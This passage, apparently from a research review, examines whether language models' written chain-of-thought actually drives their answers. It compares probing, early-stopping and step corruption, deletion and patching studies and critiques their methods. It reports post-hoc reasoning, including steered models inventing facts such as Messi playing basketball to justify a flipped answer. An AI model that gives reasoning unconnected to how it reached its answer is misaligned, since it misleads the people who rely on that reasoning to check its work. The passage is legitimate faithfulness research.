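Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found a strong effect of difficulty. The choice of questions may explain the disagreement. Scalena and colleagues dropped every response in which the model was already right without reasoning, which removed most of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues saw answers settle immediately.

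An early answer doesn't make reasoning useless, because all the questions left after this selection needed some reasoning. If Gemma 4 settles on an answer after a fifth of its text, the other four-fifths may be unnecessary, but without the first fifth the model would have been wrong.

The text after the jump evidently can still affect the model's answer, even if the original version would have left that answer unchanged. When the researchers changed a fifth of the numbers in this text, GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer to competition problems 95 per cent of the time, but when they changed half, that fell to 72 per cent.

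### Does the model use what a probe can read?

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict models' yes-or-no answers just before the reasoning began. In the table, a probe score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. Both columns are averages over five small models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Task | Probe score before reasoning | Gain in accuracy from reasoning |
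|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.91 | 9.4 points |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.75 | 9.7 points |

The two tasks with the highest probe scores gained almost nothing from reasoning, as expected if the model had settled on its answer before writing. But reasoning helped about as much on the sports questions as on logic, even though the probe could usually predict the answer. The activations may contain knowledge that makes a particular answer likely, such as which sport a player is known for, while the model still needs the written reasoning to apply that knowledge reliably.

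To test whether the models use the information that the probe picks up, Cox and colleagues pushed the activations in the probe's direction for the opposite answer. This flipped answers more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction, so the probe's direction has some influence on the answer. Some of the reasoning then contained invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. But the researchers kept pushing at every token while the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't show that the answer was settled before the first word. When they repeated it on a model trained to reason, few answers flipped with either push.

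An answer that a probe can predict may still change when the model is given reasoning that contradicts it. On the anachronism questions, every model changed its answer more than half the time when the researchers supplied misleading reasoning.

### Stopping early

If later text is often unnecessary, a system could save time by stopping once the answer has settled. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 when the probe's confidence passed a threshold and used the probe's answer. Their abstract reports saving up to 80 per cent of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. Their detailed results show savings of 68 and 50 per cent, respectively, at thresholds where the system kept 97 per cent of its original accuracy. If the original accuracy was 90 per cent, the loss would be about three percentage points.

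Stopping rules have done less well in a broader comparison. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on five models and eight benchmarks. With full reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B scored 82.4 per cent on mathematics and science. Nine of the rules lowered this score by 2.5 to 37 points, and the tenth performed much like full reasoning. Most failures came from stopping before the model had reached a reliable answer.

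Researchers identify the point of commitment in hindsight, when they know that the answer won't change again. During a run, a settled answer and a temporary one can look the same. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that a simple rule for stopping at the first strong preference often stopped too soon. Models also committed early to wrong answers. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) likewise warns that the full reasoning can still correct an answer that has stayed the same over several trials.

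Systems differ in how often more reasoning would correct a wrong answer. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026), a system answered 768 questions and stopped reasoning when it accepted an intermediate answer. It stopped on a wrong answer 25 times, and continuing would have corrected only two of them. Stopping early reduced the average time by 34 per cent and the number of correct answers from 654 to 652.

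More reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by stopping models at random points in their reasoning and sampling eight answers at each. Accuracy usually rose with more reasoning, but it fell between earlier and later points slightly more than expected by chance, by about 1.2 percentage points on average.

### An unfamiliar position

Models seldom have to answer in the middle of a thought, so the interruption itself may cause a wrong forced answer. Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers from the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of R1 became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, but probe accuracy didn't fall in the same way. The models were unlikely to be moving away from their final answers as they neared the end of their reasoning, so the forced answers were probably misleading.

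*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports something similar in arithmetic. Models could often answer from the question alone, but they did worse when interrupted during the calculation and gave stable answers only near the end. A half-finished calculation may disrupt an answer the model could otherwise give directly, in which case the curve makes the answer seem to settle later than it could have.

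Some models also keep reasoning after the forced stop. When Nguyen and colleagues let models write a full answer, Qwen3.5-4B showed signs of further reasoning in nearly half of its responses after early stops, while GPT-OSS-20B almost never did. Answers given after this extra reasoning reflect it, which makes them seem to settle earlier than they do. Allowing only one token for the answer prevents this but makes the interruption more abrupt.

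Even a clean stop can influence the result. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the words they add to obtain an answer push the model to commit when it might have kept reasoning. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of stopping rules, one rule made Qwen3.5-4B do worse on two tests of factual accuracy than it did without reasoning. The model scored 46.5 per cent under that rule, 52.4 per cent with no reasoning and 56.9 per cent with full reasoning.

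## Does altering a written step alter the answer?

Forced answering shows how much of its reasoning a model needs before it reaches its final answer, but not whether that answer depends on the particular words. To test this, researchers keep the reasoning but alter one step. The three main ways of doing so can give very different results on the same question.

In one arithmetic problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Asked how many apples it has now, a model writes "23 − 20 = 3", then "3 + 6 = 9", and answers 9.

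| Intervention | What the researcher does | Evidence that the answer depends on the step |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Changes the first step to "23 − 20 = 5", cuts the text there and lets the model continue | The model answers 11 |
| Deletion | Removes "23 − 20 = 3", keeps the rest and asks for the answer | The model no longer answers 9 |
| Patching | Leaves the text alone, but replaces the internal states at the "3" with states from a run in which the cafeteria used 18 apples and the step gave 5 | The model answers 11 |

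Deleting either step here would probably not change the answer. The first step's result still appears in the second, and the model can add 3 and 6 without writing out the sum. Neither step is necessary by this test, yet the model in Wei and colleagues' original example answered 27 when it wrote no steps.

### Corrupting a step

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserted errors into reasoning that three models had written on GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it changed a number or swapped an operator, such as plus for minus. On the other two tests, it added one of five kinds of verbal error: asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right one, reversing a conclusion, drawing a misleading analogy or contradicting a fact. Each error appeared a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the text, and the model had to continue from there. For Gemma-2-9B, this produced 21,238 continuations.

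The table shows how often the final answer became wrong, with the model's ordinary accuracy on each test in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Each model carried the error through to its answer more often on the tests where it was less accurate. The researchers conclude that written reasoning has little effect on the answer when a task is easy for the model, and affects it more as tasks approach the limit of the model's ability.

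Accuracy doesn't explain the differences between models. DeepSeek was much less accurate than Llama on GSM8K but carried fewer of the inserted errors through to its final answers. The researchers attribute this to training that taught DeepSeek to check its work. Another explanation is that they corrupted only the numbered steps DeepSeek wrote after its thinking block. The completed thinking was presumably still in the model's input, so the model could take the right answer from it. If so, these low rates show little about whether DeepSeek relied on its thinking.

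The measured differences between tests are probably too large, partly because, as described earlier, the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly. On the hardest test, those questions probably include more near-ties between answers.

The scoring program also marked some correct answers as wrong when they were words or option letters. When two people relabelled a random sample of 60 of Gemma's continuations, the rate of wrong answers on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 44 to 24 per cent. The rates in the same sample were 15 per cent on MMLU and zero on GSM8K, so the three tests stayed in the same order.

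The most convincing comparison is between MMLU subjects, which all have four answer options and received the same five kinds of error. On high-school psychology, Gemma was 93 per cent accurate, and 7.5 per cent of its corrupted continuations ended in a wrong answer. On college mathematics, it was 36 per cent accurate, and 52.2 per cent of its corrupted continuations ended in a wrong answer.

### Difficulty or the kind of error?

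The researchers inserted only numerical errors into GSM8K and only errors in words into the other tests, so differences between tests could come from either difficulty or the kind of error. They therefore ran the missing combinations on Gemma, using multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the difficult task.

| Kind of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| In numbers | 3.9% | 64.5% |
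| In words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error did more damage on the harder task. In a statistical model the researchers fitted to 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8 per cent of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8 per cent. Judging from the reported error rates, however, this statistical model explains only about a tenth of all the variation in outcomes.

The kind of error also matters more than that split suggests. In multistep arithmetic, a wrong number did 46 points more damage than a wrong sentence. The researchers place multistep arithmetic in the hardest of their four levels, yet wrong sentences did less damage there than on BIG-Bench Hard as a whole. On questions about counting and true-or-false expressions, wrong numbers did slightly less damage than wrong sentences.

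More plausibly, an error spreads when later steps use the corrupted content and the model can't easily recompute it. A long calculation uses every intermediate number, but not a sentence that asserts a wrong answer. The size of the error hardly mattered in multistep arithmetic, where adding 1 to a number spoiled 68.1 per cent of the answers and doubling the number spoiled 66.4 per cent.

The numerical result held for Llama, which carried through about 78 per cent of errors in multistep arithmetic and 12 per cent on GSM8K. The researchers couldn't make the same comparison with errors in words. When they inserted a confident wrong answer into a GSM8K solution, Llama stopped writing 97.7 per cent of the time, apparently because it treated the question as answered.

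### Why one bad step seldom spoils a word problem

These results seem to conflict with the large gains from reasoning on GSM8K. Sprague and colleagues found gains of more than 60 points for several models, so one might expect a wrong step to spoil many answers, yet corrupting a step spoiled fewer than 4 per cent of Gemma's.

The two experiments measure different effects. Sprague and colleagues compared writing steps with writing none. The corruption experiment altered one step and let Gemma keep writing. Gemma could still refer to the question, so after "23 − 20 = 5" it could write "3 + 6 = 9". The researchers labelled 94.5 per cent of the GSM8K continuations as silent bypass, meaning that the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error. They take this as a sign that the model had a shortcut to the answer. But the model may have reached the answer through the new steps it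 wrote, so resistance to one bad step doesn't show that the reasoning as a whole has no effect on the answer.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took away the opportunity for repair. They corrupted a step, cut everything after it and read the model's answer at once. Their measure uses the model's lead, which is the score it gives the correct answer minus the score of the best wrong one. For answers of several tokens, they used only the first token. The loss from corruption is

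loss = (lead with the clean text − lead with the corrupted text) / |lead with the clean text|

A loss of 100 per cent means the model no longer prefers the correct answer, and a negative loss means its preference for that answer has grown. On GSM8K, the average loss was 61.5 per cent for Gemma-2-9B, which recovered from nearly every error when it could continue. The average was about 96 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

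The clean text included all the steps, while the corrupted text stopped at the bad one. The loss therefore reflects both the error and the missing later steps, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, the two experiments are consistent with each other. On these problems the models need written steps, but they can often do without any particular step if they are allowed to write more.

The difference between early and late errors supports this. Across all three tests, Gemma gave a wrong answer after 33.5 per cent of early errors and 22.5 per cent of late ones. Much of the correct working is already in the text by the time a late error appears.

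The results for logic are less consistent. Ye and colleagues used PrOntoQA, which has chains of statements about invented categories, such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus". The loss was 84.3 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder and 20.6 per cent for Llama. For Gemma it was −52.5 per cent, meaning that corrupting and cutting the text made the model more confident in the correct answer. Gemma got 99 per cent of these questions right, so it evidently had little need for the later steps.

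Ye and colleagues also propose a "reasoning horizon", 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the text, after which steps contribute little. They place the horizon at the step where corruption does the most damage. On PrOntoQA, however, this was the last of 16 steps for two of the three models, so no steps came after it. The 70 to 85 per cent range fits some tasks and models better than others.

### Deleting a step

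The widest deletion experiment covers 16 models on up to six tasks, including film reviews, word problems and medical questions. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, split each response into sentences and ran two tests:

- Necessity: remove one sentence, supply the rest and ask for the answer. The necessity rate is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer.
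- Sufficiency: supply one sentence alone. The sufficiency rate is the share of sentences that lead the model back to its original answer.

They take high necessity and low sufficiency as signs of genuine reasoning. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Necessity, GSM8K | Sufficiency, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
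| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write reasoning steps that don't affect their answers, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models such as o4-mini depend on their steps to reach an answer.

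The low necessity rates are believable, but they don't show that the reasoning is decorative. The prompt for film reviews repeats the review along with the remaining sentences of reasoning, and the prompts for the other tasks have the same structure, so a model can answer from the question whatever happens to those sentences. DeepSeek-V3.2's necessity rate on GSM8K was only 3.6 per cent, but its accuracy was 55 points higher with reasoning than without. As in the apple example, a model may need the working as a whole even when no single sentence is necessary.

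Basu and Chakraborty reject redundancy as an explanation, arguing that a necessity rate of 0.1 per cent would imply at least a thousand independent routes to the answer. But two routes are enough. If either of two sentences gives the answer away, deleting only one never changes the answer, so the necessity rate is zero. The question itself provides another route, which the test never removes.

The high rates are harder to believe. In the sufficiency test on film reviews, o4-mini saw the whole review and one sentence of reasoning, then had to choose between "positive" and "negative". Guessing would match its earlier answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it only 1.6 per cent of the time. The program probably found no usable answer in most of the responses. A missing answer would count as a changed answer in the necessity test and as a failure in the sufficiency test. Basu and Chakraborty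 interpret that pattern as genuine reasoning.

A scoring error shows how large this effect can be. When a program misread Claude's answers about news topics, Claude's measured accuracy was 27 per cent and its necessity rate was 73 per cent. After the researchers fixed the program, accuracy was 86 per cent and necessity 3.5 per cent. Some other high necessity rates also come with implausibly low accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a necessity rate of 75.8 per cent on the same news task but got only 35.6 per cent of the topics right.

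The direct-answer condition has a similar fault. Without reasoning, Kimi-K2.5 scored 3 per cent on film reviews, again far below chance, which suggests that its responses were unusable. Basu and Chakraborty instead concluded that the model cannot answer without reasoning, after trying three stricter prompts that all scored zero. Such scores can't support the claim that reasoning raised Kimi's accuracy by 94 points on GSM8K, where its direct score was 2 per cent.

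For some models, it is also unclear how the edited text relates to the reasoning. OpenAI doesn't release o4-mini's raw reasoning, so the deleted sentences must have come from text that users can see. The model could have done its main reasoning before writing them, and it could reason privately again when given the altered version. Researchers who delete steps should state whether they edited raw reasoning, a summary or an explanation in the final response.

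The claim about reinforcement learning is therefore weak. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had one of the highest necessity rates on GSM8K, while the smaller R1 model in the corruption experiment resisted 95 per cent of errors on the same benchmark. The models and methods differ, but both experiments may have edited text around the main reasoning instead of the reasoning itself.

A more useful result comes from four sets of 100 artificial questions. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus and GPT-OSS-120B, necessity was 3 to 18 per cent on reviews with one clear opinion and 28 to 35 per cent on reviews with conflicting ones, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". When the evidence is mixed, removing one consideration can change the answer. The rate may also be higher because mixed reviews produce near-ties, where the answer changes easily for other reasons.

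Deleting a step can affect later steps even when the final answer stays the same. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) removed each part of a question and its reasoning in turn, kept the rest fixed, and measured how much less probable every later part became. In the apple example, removing "23 − 20 = 3" might make "3 + 6 = 9" much less probable while barely affecting the final answer. Across four reasoning models and five datasets, the question tended to strongly influence the first steps, then had less influence on the next ones and more again past the middle. The researchers suggest that the models return to the question to check their answers. If so, deleting a single step will often understate how much the reasoning contributes, because the model can recover information from the question.

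### Patching the states at a step

Corrupting or deleting a step changes text that the model can reread, so it may detect a contradiction with the question. Patching changes only the activations at that step and leaves the text intact. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares patches with text edits on the same steps.

Their questions require a chain of two to six lookups in a list of invented facts, each of the form "The r of X is Y". The model writes the result of each lookup before the next. For every step, the researchers made a second version of the list in which that lookup gives a different result. They knew which final answer the new result should lead to, so they could tell a switch to that answer from a random mistake. They then:

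1. ran the model on the second version and saved its activations where it wrote the new result;
2. inserted those activations at the same step of the original run, in one layer;
3. let the model continue and checked whether it gave the predicted answer.

For Qwen3-4B, text edits produced the predicted answer in 88.2 per cent of cases, compared with 76.9 per cent for patching layer 8 and 11.3 per cent for patching a random position. On the steps tested both ways, 111 answers switched only after a text edit and 14 only after a patch.

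Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the written steps, but the patch may understate it. A text edit changes the step in every layer, while the patch changes only one layer, so the layers below still process the original word. Even patching the relevant fact in the question produced the predicted answer only 83 per cent of the time. The true dependence may lie between the two results.

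The results also test the claim that answers depend more on the written reasoning when tasks are harder. For Qwen3-4B, patching succeeded 75 to 79 per cent of the time as questions grew from two lookups to six. Text edits succeeded more often than patches by 20.2 points on the shortest questions but only 6.6 on the longest, so they must have changed fewer answers as questions got longer. For Qwen3-1.7B, the success rate of patching fell from 68.4 to 29.7 per cent. On this task, then, the measured link between reasoning and answer did not strengthen as questions got longer, and it seemed to weaken in the smaller model.

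The fall in the smaller model may have another cause. The researchers kept only questions that the model originally answered correctly, but after a patch it had to complete a different chain of lookups. A model that gets each lookup right 80 per cent of the time would complete five more in a row only 33 per cent of the time. Qwen3-1.7B produced a correct answer in the required format on only 120 of the 250 questions, so some failed switches probably came from lookup mistakes after the patch. Counting how often it kept its original answer would separate these mistakes from cases where it ignored the patched step.

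The corruption experiment also measures difficulty differently, by the model's error rate on a test or subject rather than by the number of lookups used here. Even with a short chain of invented facts, the answer depends strongly on the written steps, perhaps because the model has no memory of the answer and can detect the altered result only by checking the list again. In the apple problem, it can detect the error from the numbers in the question, since 23 − 20 isn't 5.

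These questions contain no arithmetic, so the rates may not apply to word problems. However, Kudo and colleagues' patches, described in the previous section, show that models can depend on written steps in short arithmetic problems.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, report that answers depend much less on the reasoning. They replaced the states at the reasoning tokens with states from a prompt without reasoning and measured how much less probable the answer became. They then subtracted the effect of replacing states at other tokens to get an index from 0 to 1. The index, averaged over layers, was at most 0.12 for 11 models on StrategyQA.

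This evidence is weak. The StrategyQA result comes from 20 questions, with facts and steps taken from the dataset rather than written by the model. The index was also near zero on TruthfulQA, but those prompts contained only the phrase "Let's think step by step" and no reasoning for the answer to depend on. On 20 GSM8K problems, the index ranged from 0 to 0.87, but the model was DialoGPT, an old chatbot that gave the correct answers very low probabilities. Averaging over layers can also hide strong dependence in a few of them. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment, the effect of patching disappeared in the later layers, after the model had read the step.

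### Moving a state into a direct answer

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from a run with reasoning into one without. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, took the internal state at a single token of a GSM8K solution and inserted it at the end of a prompt that asked for a direct answer. If that state contained the solution, the model might be able to answer without writing the steps.

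Llama 3.1 8B was right 8.7 per cent of the time when answering directly and 84.6 per cent with reasoning. At least one patch led to the right answer on 99.5 per cent of the problems, including most of those the model had got wrong with reasoning. But the researchers tested every token in about half the layers, so a 150-token solution would give them about 2,500 chances to find a patch that worked. The average success rate was only 18 to 33 per cent, depending on the layer.

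What the model wrote after the patch is more informative.

| Response after the patch | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning in words | 62.5% |
| Equations only | 51.8% |
| Brief, partial reasoning | 36.6% |
| Answer only | 10.8% |

When the model gave only an answer, it did little better than without a patch. Judging from how common each type of response was, more than four-fifths of the successes came from responses in which the model wrote steps again. So the patch usually seems to have restarted the reasoning rather than supplied a finished solution.

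The timing fits this explanation. Patching in states from the first quarter of the solution succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 22.0 per cent for the last quarter. If the states mainly carried the result of the calculation, the late ones should have worked best. Some successes didn't require information from the solution. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states in successful patches with random values of the same overall size, 20.7 per cent of those patches still led to the right answer.

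In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model answered the same way with and without reasoning. They removed internal features that were active in both cases, which made the answer less probable. Removing the same number of other features had almost no effect. The two ways of answering therefore shared much of what produced the final choice, though this may not hold for questions where reasoning changes the answer.

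### Comparing the three interventions

The interventions answer different questions, and a low score has a different innocent explanation in each.

| Intervention | What it estimates | Why it may miss real dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt a step and let the model continue | How often one error spreads to the answer | The model repairs the error in later steps |
| Corrupt a step and read the answer at once | The combined effect of the error and the missing later steps | Earlier steps already settle the answer |
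| Delete a step | What the step adds to the question and the other steps | Its result appears elsewhere, or the model works it out again |
| Patch the states at a step | How far the answer depends on those activations | Other layers still carry the original step |
| Patch a reasoning state into a direct answer | Whether one state is enough to lead to the right answer | The information is spread over several tokens |

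By task, the results agree best on arithmetic and least on formal logic.

| Task | Where the results agree | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | Models need written steps, but most can recover from one altered step | How far reasoning models depend on their raw thinking |
| Longer arithmetic | A wrong number usually spoils the answer in the two models tested | Whether larger models repair the error |
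| Exam questions | An altered step matters little where the model is accurate, and more in subjects it finds hard | How many changed answers were near-ties |
| Film reviews | Deleting one sentence seldom matters when the review is clear | Whether the high rates for some models are scoring failures |
| Chains of invented facts | Altering the words or the states changes most answers in Qwen3-4B | Whether the smaller model ignores its steps or makes later mistakes |
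| Formal logic | No consistent result across models | Whether the differences come from the models or the method |
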